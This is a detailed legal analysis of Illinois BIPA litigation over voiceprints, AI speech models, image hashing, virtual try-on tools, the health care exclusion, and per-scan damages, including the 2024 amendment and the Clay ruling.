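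Account links are weak evidence that voice data could identify Delgado if they show only that she was logged in when she sent a message. Meta would know as much if she had sent a typed message or a picture of a tree. The example of Jan in Marsha's living room is a better test because the speaker is not the account holder. Evidence that Meta could recognize Delgado's voice on somebody else's device would show that the voice data themselves could identify her.

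But account links can also supply the samples that such a match requires. A bank that recognises customers by voice usually enrols them first, by asking each customer to repeat a phrase and storing a vector under the customer's name. Meta argued that it had no voiceprints because it had never enrolled anyone. Judge Illston disagreed, holding that other ways of linking a voice to a person could serve the same purpose. A year of voice messages from one account is a labelled collection of the account holder's speech. Somebody else may occasionally use the account, but the collection could still be more useful than a single phrase.

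BIPA sets no required level of accuracy, and the ruling leaves open how accurately a system must match voices to count as capable of identifying someone. A system that could narrow a voice down to 50 of Delgado's acquaintances would be more useful than guessing, but it would not identify her.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, the judge also declined to "precisely delineate at what point voice data transforms" from a recording into a voiceprint. She could find a factual dispute without an exact line, but a jury will need some guidance on what to look for. Reports of the decision already describe the dispute differently. MLex describes it as whether Meta has the capability to identify Delgado from the recordings she uploaded, in which case owning the right software might be enough. Kaamel describes it as whether Meta processed her voice in a manner capable of identifying her, which would require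 Delgado to show that Meta did something to her recordings.

### Meta's objection and the refused appeal

In June 2026 Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that the question was whether a recording on its own becomes a voiceprint because a company has the technical ability to convert it. Meta said that the conversion would produce "an entirely different type of data", which could identify the speaker only when combined with other data Meta held. In July it added that it had never used this capability, and that the new data would only "possibly" be capable of identifying anyone, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026).

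If Meta has described the ruling correctly, a company with speaker recognition software and a way to connect voices to names would need a signed release before recording a customer service call or keeping a voicemail, even if it never ran the software on the recording. "Voiceprint" would then cover almost any voice recording the company held, so the legislature could have written "voice recording" instead.

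The verbs in section 15(b) also support Meta's reading, because a company can hardly gain control of a voiceprint that nobody has made. People would still be protected under that reading if Meta later decided to convert the recordings into voiceprints. The conversion would count as capturing voiceprints, so BIPA would require notice and consent first.

The main weakness of that last point is that nobody outside Meta would see the conversion happen. It could take place on Meta's servers, perhaps years after the user sent the message, and leave no trace in the product. Under Judge Illston's test, a company must get permission while the user still knows she is handing over a recording. That is a good reason for a legislature to regulate recordings held by companies that can analyse them, but it doesn't show that the Illinois legislature did so by using the word "voiceprint".

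Judge Illston refused the appeal in July. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) quotes her as saying that Meta "strains to frame its question a 'purely legal' one" and that *Zellmer* had already provided the controlling standard. She was right that the strength of Delgado's case depends on disputed facts about Meta's systems. *Zellmer* is less helpful on the question Meta asked, because Facebook had already computed the face signatures in that case. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider whether a company that had computed nothing might be covered because it owned the software. That question would hardly arise with faces, because a company would start from photographs, which BIPA expressly excludes.

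Meta can raise the point again if it loses and appeals the final judgment. Until then, other companies know from the ruling that they may need consent for recordings, but not which ones.

### Siri's feature vectors

Apple faces a similar claim in an Illinois state court, but the plaintiffs say that the company has already computed the numbers. On 29 January 2026, Judge Michael Mullen of the Circuit Court of Cook County certified a class in *Zaluda v. Apple* that covers Illinois residents who have used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, since 19 September 2014. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, reports that more than 13 million Apple IDs had an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri, and that a former Siri director testified that about 20% to 30% of device owners turn it on. The estimated class size is therefore between 2.6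 and 3.9 million people.

The plaintiffs' case depends on how Siri turns speech into text. They say its speech recogniser automatically computes "biometric feature vectors" from everything every user says to it, and that these vectors could identify the speaker. Apple argued that Siri is optional, that people activate it in different ways and that its software changed over the years. The judge answered that people who never enabled Siri are not in the class, and that the recogniser processes everyone else's speech the same way. He thought the other Siri features some users had turned on could at most give them additional claims.

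A claim about capability is well suited to a class action. If the plaintiffs had to prove that Apple identified each user by voice, the court might need to examine millions of users' histories. But what the feature vectors could reveal depends on Apple's software, so the court can decide that question for everyone from one set of evidence. Judge Rosenstengel certified the class in the Apple Photos case for a similar reason.

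The broad reading of "voiceprint" that helped the plaintiffs get a class could hurt them at trial. Feature vectors are a normal step in transcription, so if they count as voiceprints whenever someone could use them to recognise a speaker, much dictation software makes voiceprints of its users. The McDonald's case offers a narrower approach. In Kaamel's summary of the ruling, the judge thought that characteristics such as pitch, volume and accent could not individually identify a person. The claim survived because the restaurant's system allegedly combined its measurements to recognise repeat customers. The plaintiffs in the Siri case would have a stronger case if they could show that Apple ran, or at least possessed, a system that recognises people from these particular vectors.

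Judge Mullen has not decided whether the vectors can identify a speaker. Maatman and colleagues report that he found this plausibly alleged, and certifying a class does not prove it. An expert could test the claim by taking the vectors from a few hundred volunteers, training a speaker recognition network on some of their sentences and measuring how often it recognises the same people in others. Even if the network did well, the court would still have to decide whether it counts as part of Apple's capability.

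### Voices inside a model

On 12 May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Meta in federal court in Chicago. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by their lawyers at Loevy & Loevy, alleges that Meta trained speech models on recordings of their work without asking them. One of the models, Voicebox, can read text aloud in a person's voice, given a two-second recording of it. The same group has brought related suits against Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and several other companies, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*.

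The plaintiffs allege that their voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's models, the numbers adjusted during training, so Meta cannot look them up and delete them as it could entries in a database. They therefore ask the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. The lawsuits over IBM's face dataset left open whether a trained model is itself covered.

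This theory conflates the model's representation of a single voice with the model's parameters. When somebody gives Voicebox a two-second sample, the model represents that speaker's voice to copy it, and a representation good enough to copy a voice may well be good enough to recognise it. But every recording in the training data helped to set the parameters, and no particular group of them necessarily belongs to Carol Marin, the broadcaster named first in the complaint.

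Voicebox needs only two seconds of audio to imitate a speaker who was not in its training data, so a good imitation doesn't show that Meta trained on that person's voice either. If the model could produce a recognisable imitation of Marin without being given a sample of her voice, that would be much better evidence that it had retained something specific to her voice.

The complaint argues that the data's legal status should depend on their function, whatever engineers call them, and describes that function as reproducing a voice. BIPA's definition of biometric information refers to identifying an individual, so a test based on function might help Meta. The plaintiffs would probably do better with Judge Illston's approach, under which data made for one purpose can count because they could serve another.

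Section 15(c) forbids a company to sell or otherwise profit from biometric data. In 2024 Judge Illston dismissed Delgado's claim under it because Delgado had not alleged that her voiceprint was so much a part of a product that selling the product meant selling access to her data. The Chicago plaintiffs have also tried to fill that gap, by alleging that the biometric data and the product are now "the same thing".

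According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Meta asked Judge Steven Seeger in late July to dismiss the suit, arguing that nothing supports the claim that it used these plaintiffs' recordings. Much of the complaint rests on "information and belief" because Meta has not published a full list of its training data. If the judge requires more than that, people whose voices a company gathered from the internet may have trouble getting far enough in court to see the list. Delgado had an easier start because she knew she had given Meta her voice.

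### Four tests for unused capability

These cases involve different degrees of capability, which the phrase "could identify" does not separate. From narrowest to broadest, a court could require the following:

| Test | What would be covered | Where the rulings stand |
|---|---|---|
| Used to identify | Data with which the company has actually identified someone | Judge Illston rejected this test in 2024 |
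| Able to identify as stored | Data that the company has made and could use to identify someone without converting them first | Enough for *Delgado* in 2024, on the facts alleged; *Zellmer* also examined data that Facebook had made |
| Able after a processing step the company has | Recordings or other data that the company's existing software could convert | The 2026 *Delgado* ruling, if Meta describes it correctly |
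| Able after a step the company could build | Recordings that the company could learn to convert | No ruling here adopts it |

The Siri class falls between the second and third tests. Apple allegedly stores, or at least computes, the feature vectors, but they were made to find words, and recognising a speaker from them would probably take another network. The plaintiffs meet the second test if they prove that a simple comparison of the vectors is enough to identify people; otherwise they need the third. The Chicago plaintiffs claim to meet the second test because the voiceprints are supposedly already in the model, but no judge has ruled on that claim.

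The 2025 order on evidence in *Delgado* went beyond systems that Meta had set up for Illinois users, but it did not adopt the fourth test, because evidence can be relevant without being enough to win. The third and fourth tests are still hard to separate in practice. Anyone can download free speaker recognition software, and a competent programmer could have it working in an afternoon. A court would have to decide whether a company "has" software that it could install so easily. The revoked executive order on AI raised a similar difficulty by covering models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous.

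Suppose an Illinois plumbing firm has 10,000 recorded calls, filed by customer, and no software for analysing voices. An employee then installs a free speaker recognition program to sort the speakers in a podcast. Under the third test, the firm may now possess 10,000 voiceprints and need a public policy and a schedule for destroying them, even though nobody has opened the recordings. It is even less clear whether the firm should have asked customers for consent before recording them, when it had no way to recognise anyone by voice.

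## Image matching and virtual try-on: software that names nobody

Much of the software that processes pictures of faces doesn't need anyone's name. A social network may check uploads for copies of illegal images, and a shop's website may draw glasses or lipstick on a customer's face. People have sued over both uses under BIPA, so judges have had to apply a law about identifiers to software that isn't designed to identify anyone.

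### How PhotoDNA matches pictures

X (formerly Twitter) checked uploaded pictures with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that finds copies of pictures by comparing their "hashes". Biometric Update's *BIPA suit against X Corp killed as judge hashes out biometric identifiers* describes a hash as a number based on the shading of sections of the image.

A simplified hash could divide a portrait of Anna into four squares and record the average brightness of each, from 0 to 100. The portrait might get the hash (80, 60, 30, 50), and a smaller, slightly blurred copy might get (79, 61, 30, 49). The distance between them is about 1.7, so the software reports a copy. A different portrait of Anna, taken outdoors, might get (40, 75, 90, 20), which is about 80 away from the first. Real hashes are more elaborate but serve the same purpose.

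Google's researchers trained FaceNet, a face recognition network, to give two different photographs of Anna similar vectors, while a hash for finding copies should give them different values. The hash works just as well on a photograph of a car. Comparing the hash of Anna's portrait with those of every picture on the internet would find other copies of that portrait, but not other pictures of Anna.

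### Why Martell lost

Mark Martell, who had uploaded a photograph of himself to X, argued that making a hash of any picture with a face in it "necessitates creating a scan of that person's facial geometry". In June 2024, Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint in *Martell v. X Corp* because it contained no facts to support this claim. Martell had not alleged that PhotoDNA, the hashing software at issue, detected or measured faces, and the hash might have represented the whole picture.

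The judge compared this with complaints that courts had allowed to proceed. Lindabeth Rivera had alleged that Google's software located her face and recorded its contours. In *Sosa v. Onfido*, a 2022 case about checking customers' identity documents, the software allegedly found the faces on an ID card and in a photograph, computed a faceprint of each and scored their similarity.

Four days before the Ninth Circuit decided *Zellmer*, Judge Harjani also held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and found that the complaint did not allege that a hash could. This ground is weaker than the first, because a hash can sometimes lead to a name. If the police already know who appears in a picture, they can identify the person in a copy that a hash match turns up on X. But the name would come from their records about the picture, and the match would work equally well if the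 picture showed the back of the person's head.

The first ground depends on how broadly a court reads "face geometry". When a face fills the frame, the squares over the eyes will be darker than those over the cheeks, so a hash with enough squares preserves a rough arrangement of the face's parts. Judge Donato's dictionary reading in the Facebook case might cover that. Judge Harjani's distinction between scanning a photograph and scanning a face gives a more sensible result, provided that PhotoDNA treats an eye and a window alike. He did not have to decide whether it does, because he held only that Martell had not alleged enough, and he gave Martell two weeks to try again. Biometric Update overstated the ruling when it reported that he had determined that a hash is not a scan of facial geometry.

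X also tried, and failed, to defend itself under section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith, and X said it was looking for child-exploitation images and similar content. The judge found no case in which a court had let section 230 override BIPA. He added that X had the burden of proving the defence and that nothing in Martell's complaint conceded X's good faith. Because a plaintiff has to allege facts that fit BIPA's definition, while a company usually has to prove a separate defence, X won on the definition at a stage when it could not win on section 230.

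If BIPA covered hashes, X might need a signed release from everyone pictured in an upload, including people whose pictures strangers posted. Goldman (2024), in *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*, hoped the suit would fail. He feared that if privacy law made child sexual abuse material (CSAM) harder to fight, regulators would ignore the cause and respond with "draconian measures" against the internet as a whole. That concern is a good reason for a legislature to write an exemption, but it matters less in court, because Illinois judges apply clear statutory language even when the consequences are harsh.

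### How virtual try-on places a product

Virtual try-on software looks for faces and typically uses the positions of landmarks, such as the pupils, the bridge of the nose and the outline of the lips, to place the product.

Suppose the software finds Anna's pupils at pixel coordinates (210, 300) and (330, 316) in a video frame. They are √(120² + 16²) ≈ 121 pixels apart, and the line between them tilts by about 8 degrees. If the lenses in the shop's picture of a pair of glasses are 605 pixels apart, the software shrinks that picture to a fifth of its size, tilts it by 8 degrees and centres it between her eyes. It repeats this for each frame, so the glasses follow her head. For lipstick, it can trace the outline of her lips and colour the area inside.

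The Seventh Circuit's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025) describes how virtual try-on works for a customer. The customer presses a "try on" button on a phone and lets Amazon use the camera. They can then see the product on live video, on a photograph or, in "model mode", on somebody else's face. Amazon used two such programs, its own and one from a company called ModiFace.

Anna's measurements are face geometry in the ordinary sense, more clearly than the 128 learned numbers in an Apple faceprint. But they are a poor way to recognise her, because the distance of 121 pixels grows when she leans towards the camera and many other people would produce the same number. Ratios between dozens of landmarks would tell people apart better, and a judge accepted that IBM's measurements of 68 points could identify someone. A tool for placing glasses may need only a few points. If BIPA requires both face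 geometry and the ability to identify, try-on data may easily count as face geometry but fail to identify anyone, while a learned vector may identify someone without counting as face geometry.

### Linking a scan to a customer

Most judges in these cases have asked whether the company could connect a scan with a person, and have not examined how distinctive the measurements are.

CVS used a Kodak system to check whether customers' passport photographs met official requirements, including head size and position, open eyes and a closed mouth. In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc* (N.D. Ill. 2022), Judge Robert Gettleman rejected CVS's argument that BIPA applied only if it had actually used the scans to identify people. But the scans had to make CVS capable of identifying them, so the claim survived only after the plaintiffs added that they had given CVS their contact details. Bott (2023) reports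 in *CVS Must Face Revised Privacy Suit Over Passport Photos* that the judge also found it plausible that the system had to scan a face to tell whether the eyes or mouth were open.

Judges then applied the same test to virtual try-on. In *Clarke v. Aveda Corporation* (2023), Judge Mary Rowland dismissed a claim about a tool for previewing hair colours because the complaint did not show that Aveda could identify its users. Six weeks later, in *Castelaz v. Estée Lauder*, Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed a claim about a tool for virtually trying on make-up. Polowitz (2024), in *Not Enough in Estee Lauder BIPA Suit*, quotes her finding that the plaintiffs offered no specific facts showing that Estée Lauder could identify them from the scans, even with other information available to it. Judge Jenkins dismissed the Samsung complaint on similar grounds later that year.

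Other judges have let very similar claims proceed. In *Brown v. AS Beauty Group LLC*, Judge LaShonda Hunt of the Northern District of Illinois said that whether plaintiffs must allege a capacity to identify was "a closer question" on which courts in the district "have gone both ways". She followed the 2022 ruling in *Kukovec v. Estée Lauder* on whether the seller had collected anything. The judge there had reasoned that a tool that fits make-up to the shape of a face presumably has to collect biometric data to work. That inference supports the claim that the software measured a face, but it does not show that the seller could identify the customer.

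Courts have now ruled both ways on Estée Lauder's brands. *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit* (Wood, 2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a suit against MAC Cosmetics, an Estée Lauder brand, finding it plausible that the face scans could identify customers. The complaint alleged that face recognition software could use the measurements to find the same person wherever her face appeared on the internet, according to BeautyMatter's *MAC Cosmetics’ Biometric Blind Spot* (2026). If that allegation is enough, nearly any plaintiff could copy it, and the requirement that scans be capable of identifying people would rarely end a case early. The allegation may also be untrue of measurements made to place lipstick, but a judge cannot settle that without evidence.

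Plaintiffs can also use patents to fill the gap. Oberly's *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric ‘identifiers’ and ‘information’* compares *Martell* with *Tibbs v. Arlo*, the delivery drivers' case about home security cameras. The cameras could distinguish people from animals but did not have full face recognition. The drivers relied partly on Arlo patents that they said showed its scans could identify individuals. The judge thought it "entirely possible" that the evidence would show no face scans at all, but let the case go ahead.

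### The Amazon class

Tanya Svoboda used the virtual try-on feature on Amazon's mobile site to try on lipstick in 2020. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld a class of people who had used the feature in Illinois since September 2016. The court estimated the class at more than 100,000 people. According to Justia's *Svoboda v. Inc. et al*, the class excludes those who used it only in model mode or for hair colour.

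The decision does not conflict with *Castelaz*, because the court did not decide whether Amazon's facial data were biometric identifiers. It listed this among the questions that a court could answer once for the whole class, along with whether Amazon had collected or possessed the data. Judge Michael Scudder wrote that the feature captures users' "facial geometry", but this was in his description of how the feature worked, before he turned to the rules on class actions.

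Most of the argument was about location, because BIPA does not apply outside Illinois. Amazon said a court would have to establish where each customer had been. The plaintiffs proposed using billing addresses, the approximate location of internet addresses, and sworn statements. Amazon's expert reported that its supplier's lowest accuracy estimate for locating a mobile connection was 54% within 100 kilometres. The court thought the three kinds of evidence together could show that a customer was more likely than not in Illinois. It also noted that the plaintiffs had already spent over $100,000 on expert work about the software, which hardly anyone would do for an individual claim.

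The evidence of location may also help the plaintiffs on identification. Amazon keeps records of try-on use with the billing address of the customer's account, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clarke* alleged no such link. Under Judge Gettleman's test, these records could make Amazon capable of identifying its customers. But, like Meta's account links, they identify a customer without any biometric data. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that Amazon kept the measurements with the record, or could match them with another picture of the customer.

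Some customers may also have used the feature without signing in. If the test depends on what Amazon knew about each person, the result could differ for them, which would make a single answer for all customers less suitable.

In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to rehear *Tanya Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026). Amazon said it would ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026).

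### Who is a patient?

Sellers of glasses have a defence under BIPA's health care exclusion that sellers of lipstick lack. The exclusion's first clause removes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" from the definition of biometric identifiers. Its second clause removes information "collected, used, or stored for health care treatment, payment, or operations under" the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law.

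The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted both clauses in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), in which nurses had sued over fingerprint scanners on hospital medicine cabinets. The court held that the "or" between the clauses separates two alternatives, so information that satisfies either one is exempt. The second clause does not mention patients, so it could cover a nurse's fingerprint. The court also held that, because the clause says "under" HIPAA, treatment, payment and operations have the meanings given in the federal law.

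Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses for screen use, invoked the first clause of the exclusion when Macaire Marino sued it in state court in 2022 over its try-on tool. On appeal, Gunnar cited three rulings from 2020 to 2023 in which federal judges had applied the exclusion to people trying on glasses or sunglasses online. One judge had used HIPAA's broad definition of health care. Another had relied on a dictionary whose definitions of a patient included "the recipient of any of various personal services". Two of the three had relied on the fact that non-prescription sunglasses are medical devices under federal rules.

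In the Appellate Court of Illinois' *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (2024), Justice Mikva rejected all of these arguments. After *Mosby*, HIPAA's definitions apply only to the second clause. One dictionary definition of "patient" covers recipients of "personal services", many of which have nothing to do with medicine, so she chose the other definition, a person awaiting or under medical care. The federal category that includes sunglasses also includes bandages, bedpans and toothbrushes, and she did not think that buying a toothbrush made anyone a patient. She accepted that, with remote appointments, a health care setting might be almost anywhere, which leaves the word "patient" as the main limit on the first clause.

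The ruling covered only non-prescription sunglasses. The trial judge had already dismissed the claims about prescription glasses under the second clause, because the HIPAA regulations count selling a device "in accordance with a prescription" as health care. If the same software took the same measurements of Anna's face once for prescription glasses and once for sunglasses, BIPA might cover only the scan for sunglasses. BIPA requires consent before the scan, but a seller may not know which kind of scan it is making if customers supply a prescription only at the checkout.

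### "For", "treatment" and "under"

When William Clements sued Gunnar in federal court, the company relied on the second clause instead and won. The Seventh Circuit revived the case on 10 July 2026 in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*.

The trial judge had reasoned that relieving eye strain is health care under the federal regulation, which includes preventive care and services affecting "the structure or function of the body". Judge Frank Easterbrook replied that this reasoning relied on Gunnar's own claim that its glasses relieved eye strain. A complaint does not have to disprove a defence in advance, and Gunnar would normally have to support this defence with evidence.

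Judge Easterbrook then considered the wording of the exclusion, which required the data to be "for" treatment. Gunnar itself said that it used the data to show customers how the glasses would look, so even if the glasses had a health benefit, the scan seemed "aesthetic, not medical". A scan might be for treatment if people were more likely to wear better-looking prescription glasses. But Gunnar claimed the exclusion for all its glasses, including those sold without a prescription, and he did not think that $5 sunglasses from a drug store could count as medical "treatment".

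The word "under" raised a further problem. It implied, he wrote, that a company must comply with HIPAA to be exempt, since Illinois had probably wanted to avoid regulating the same data twice. The complaint did not show whether Gunnar complied. That reading is harder to defend than the other two. In *Mosby*, "under" told readers where to find definitions, which does not require anyone to have obeyed the federal law. The concern about double regulation also supports a third possibility, that the company must be subject to HIPAA, whether or not it complies. The difference matters for some companies:

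| Meaning of "under" HIPAA | Hospital that breaks HIPAA's privacy rules | Seller outside HIPAA that follows its rules voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| As HIPAA defines the terms | Exempt | Exempt if its scans fit the definitions |
| By a company subject to HIPAA | Exempt | Not exempt |
| In compliance with HIPAA | Not exempt | Possibly exempt |

(The table assumes that the hospital's scans are for treatment.) Quarles asks whether a company could gain the exemption by complying voluntarily, and the answer depends on which row is right. Judge Easterbrook did not choose a row. He wrote that the court had resolved none of these points as a matter of law, and that evidence might still show that the tool improved the physical fit of prescription glasses.

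The Illinois legislature borrowed from HIPAA instead of writing its own definition of health care, but the definition is in a federal regulation, not in HIPAA itself. A federal agency can change that regulation without Illinois's approval. Judge Easterbrook noted that both sides assumed the regulation was valid. If they had not, a case about whether an Illinois shopper had consented to a face scan might have required the court to decide whether the agency had the authority to issue the regulation.

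### When the definition is conceded

In the Seventh Circuit, Gunnar did not deny that BIPA covers information about faces or claim to have followed the rules on consent and retention, so its case rested entirely on the exemption. The opinion does not explain why Gunnar didn't also argue, as Estée Lauder had, that it could not identify anyone from a scan.

Relying on the health care exclusion put Gunnar at a procedural disadvantage. Judge Jenkins dismissed the suit against Estée Lauder because the plaintiffs had not alleged something the definition required. The exclusion is also part of the definition in section 10, but the Seventh Circuit treated it as a defence, so the gaps in the complaint counted against Gunnar. A company that argues from the core definition may win before anyone has examined its software, while one that relies on an exemption may first have to produce evidence about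 its products, its customers and its compliance with another law.

By July 2026, four years after Marino sued, a state and a federal appeals court had each interpreted half of the exclusion, in ways that helped or hurt Gunnar, without needing to consider what Gunnar's software measured.

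## White Castle and Union Pacific: how damages affect interpretation

A company that loses a dispute over a BIPA definition may owe money to everyone whose face, voice or finger it scanned. Judges may naturally prefer a narrow meaning when a broad one could ruin the defendant. The Illinois Supreme Court's main rulings on lawsuits and damages under the Act concern fingerprints, which BIPA explicitly lists as biometric identifiers, so they show how that court treats heavy liability when nobody disputes the definition.

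### A thumbprint at Six Flags

In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, went on a school trip to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and he had to scan his thumb to collect it. She alleged in her complaint that Six Flags had not told her about the scan in writing, obtained her consent or published a policy on destroying the data. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused his thumbprint.

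An appeals court held that someone who alleges only a "technical violation" is not a "person aggrieved" and cannot sue. All seven justices of the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Chief Justice Karmeier relied on a 1913 decision under which a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, even if they lose nothing as a result. He added that the legislature had required actual damage in its consumer fraud law and could have done the same in BIPA.

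In his reasoning, the penalties supported the broader reading. Private suits were the only way to enforce the Act, and he thought that liability without proof of harm gave companies "the strongest possible incentive" to obey it. "Compliance should not be difficult," he wrote. That was a fair thing to say about Six Flags, which could have put a consent form on the page where Alexander's mother bought the pass. It is less convincing for photo software that measures strangers' faces, because a company can't respond to the incentive if it has no way to ask them for consent.

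### A claim for every scan

Latrina Cothron had worked for the hamburger chain White Castle since 2004. She scanned her finger to see her pay stubs and use the restaurant's computers, and an outside company checked the scans. Midpage's *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023) reports her claim that White Castle did not get her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle replied that it could collect her fingerprint only once, because she lost control of it at the first scan. If so, her claim dated from 2008 and she had sued too late.

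On 17 February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Cothron. The court held that a separate claim arises each time a company scans or transmits biometric data without consent, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). Justice Rochford, writing for the majority, reasoned that the system could not compare Cothron's fingerprint with the stored copy without capturing the fingerprint again.

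The amounts at stake grow quickly under this rule. Suppose an employee scans a finger twice a day for 250 working days, and the employer was negligent:

2 × 250 × $1,000 = $500,000

If repeated scans count once, the employee can recover $1,000. For a reckless violation the figures are $2.5 million and $5,000.

Restaurant Business' *White Castle says recent court decision could cost chain $17B* reports that White Castle estimated its exposure at $17 billion for about 9,500 current and former employees. That is about $1.8 million each, or roughly three and a half years of scanning twice a day at the rate for negligent violations. The arithmetic is plausible, but it assumes that a judge would award the full amount for every scan. The majority said that judges don't have to, because damages under the Act are discretionary.

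Justice Overstreet, writing for the dissenters, agreed with White Castle that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. He argued that the legislature could not have intended such ruinous liability, and that employees would now have a reason to delay suing while the damages grew. His point about delay is good, because the Act is supposed to prevent harm. But the majority's reading fits the Act's verbs better, because a time clock that takes a new image of a finger each morning does "capture" it each morning.

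The *White Castle* majority acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature. Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023) reports that the majority asked the legislature to "make clear its intent regarding the assessment of damages under the Act."

### The 2024 amendment

The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024, less than eighteen months after the ruling. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, the person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar rule covers repeated disclosures. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* describes the limit as one recovery per person per method, so an employer that replaced its finger scanners with face scanners might still owe the same employee twice.

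"Method" may be harder to apply to software. If Apple replaced the network that computes faceprints, the new network could produce different numbers for the same face. A court would then have to decide whether Apple was still using the same method, so a provision meant to simplify damages would raise a new technical question.

The amendment matters a lot for photo software, which measures faces automatically. If Anna's phone holds 900 pictures of her, a claim for every scan could be worth $900,000 at the negligent rate, while a single recovery is worth $1,000. But a large class can threaten a company even under the single-recovery rule. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that up to $32.5 billion is still at stake in the Apple Photos case.

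Legislators had been slower to act before the court asked them to. They had proposed limits on damages in earlier years, according to Nixon Peabody, and four years had passed since *Rosenbach* made it easy to sue. They also left the list of biometric identifiers unchanged, although courts had been arguing about photographs since 2015. White Castle's estimate showed a simple problem that they could fix by changing how violations are counted. Deciding whether a learned vector is a scan of face geometry would have required them to take a position on the technology.

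Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) describes a surge of new suits by plaintiffs' lawyers between the legislature's vote on the amendment and the governor's signature. The amendment did not say whether it applied to pending cases, so filing before it became law might preserve a claim for every scan.

### Does the limit apply to older cases?

Reginald Clay sued the railway company Union Pacific over about 1,500 scans. If each scan counted separately, he could seek up to $7.5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Under the amendment, he could get at most $5,000.

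Federal trial judges had disagreed about such cases. Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Rules BIPA Single Violation Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2024) reports that on 13 November 2024 one judge applied the limit to a pending suit. Nine days later, Judge Georgia Alexakis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to do so in *Schwartz v. Supply Network, Inc.*, and most judges who later faced the question agreed with her.

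On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, which combined three appeals. Under Illinois law, a change in remedies applies to pending cases, but a change in rights and duties usually does not. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains why the court considered the 2024 amendment a change in remedies. The legislature had amended section 20, on damages, and left the duties in section 15 unchanged. The new words, "at most, one recovery", also concerned what a plaintiff can recover.

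The plaintiffs objected that the amendment would erase thousands of past violations. According to Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the court answered that the amendment "simply changed the statutory award of damages available to plaintiffs". Because a judge could always have awarded less, nobody had been guaranteed a payment for every scan. *Cothron* did not prevent this result either. DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that the court read *Cothron* as addressing when a claim arises, not what "violation" means in section 20.

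It seems strained to call a cut from $7.5 million to $5,000 procedural. But the usual objection to applying a law to the past, that people relied on the old one when they acted, seems weak here. Union Pacific had the same duty to get consent before and after August 2024, and Clay's reason for letting his finger be scanned was not that he expected to be paid per scan.

Illinois state courts do not have to follow *Clay*, and most of the state trial courts that ruled before it had reached the opposite conclusion. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit* quotes the trial judge in Clay's case, who counted state rulings among the "overwhelming" number against applying the limit to pending suits. When Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared after the ruling, no Illinois appellate court had considered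 the question. According to Beecher Local, some observers had expected the Seventh Circuit to send the question to the Illinois Supreme Court, as it had in *Cothron*.

*Clay* may also move cases out of the federal courts it binds. A plaintiff who sues alone in federal court under state law generally needs a claim worth more than $75,000, and a class action usually needs more than $5 million in total. The defendant in *Schwartz* had argued that the amendment put its former delivery driver's claim below the $75,000 threshold. At $1,000 per person, a class needs more than 5,000 members to exceed $5 million. Smaller employers may therefore face suits in state court, which could still allow damages for every scan in an old case. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink even though the ruling is federal.

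### Did heavy liability lead to narrow definitions?

The best evidence that damages affect interpretation is *Zellmer*, where the Ninth Circuit gave the threat of perpetual liability as one reason for reading "identifier" narrowly. The three dissenters in *Cothron* also treated the cost of damages as a clue to what the legislature meant.

But Meta's difficulty in *Zellmer* was that it could not get consent from strangers, and it would have had the same difficulty if the penalty were $100 per person. The passage therefore shows the court's concern about a duty that a company can't perform, and is little evidence that the size of the penalty mattered. The court also held in the same opinion that BIPA protects non-users, however harsh the result.

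The clearest evidence on the other side comes from the Illinois Supreme Court. In *Rosenbach* it used the threat of liability to support a broad reading, and in *Cothron* the majority accepted a reading that might cost one restaurant chain $17 billion. In both cases the court was interpreting words outside section 10, but a court willing to accept such damages when interpreting "collect" would have little reason to avoid them when interpreting "voiceprint".

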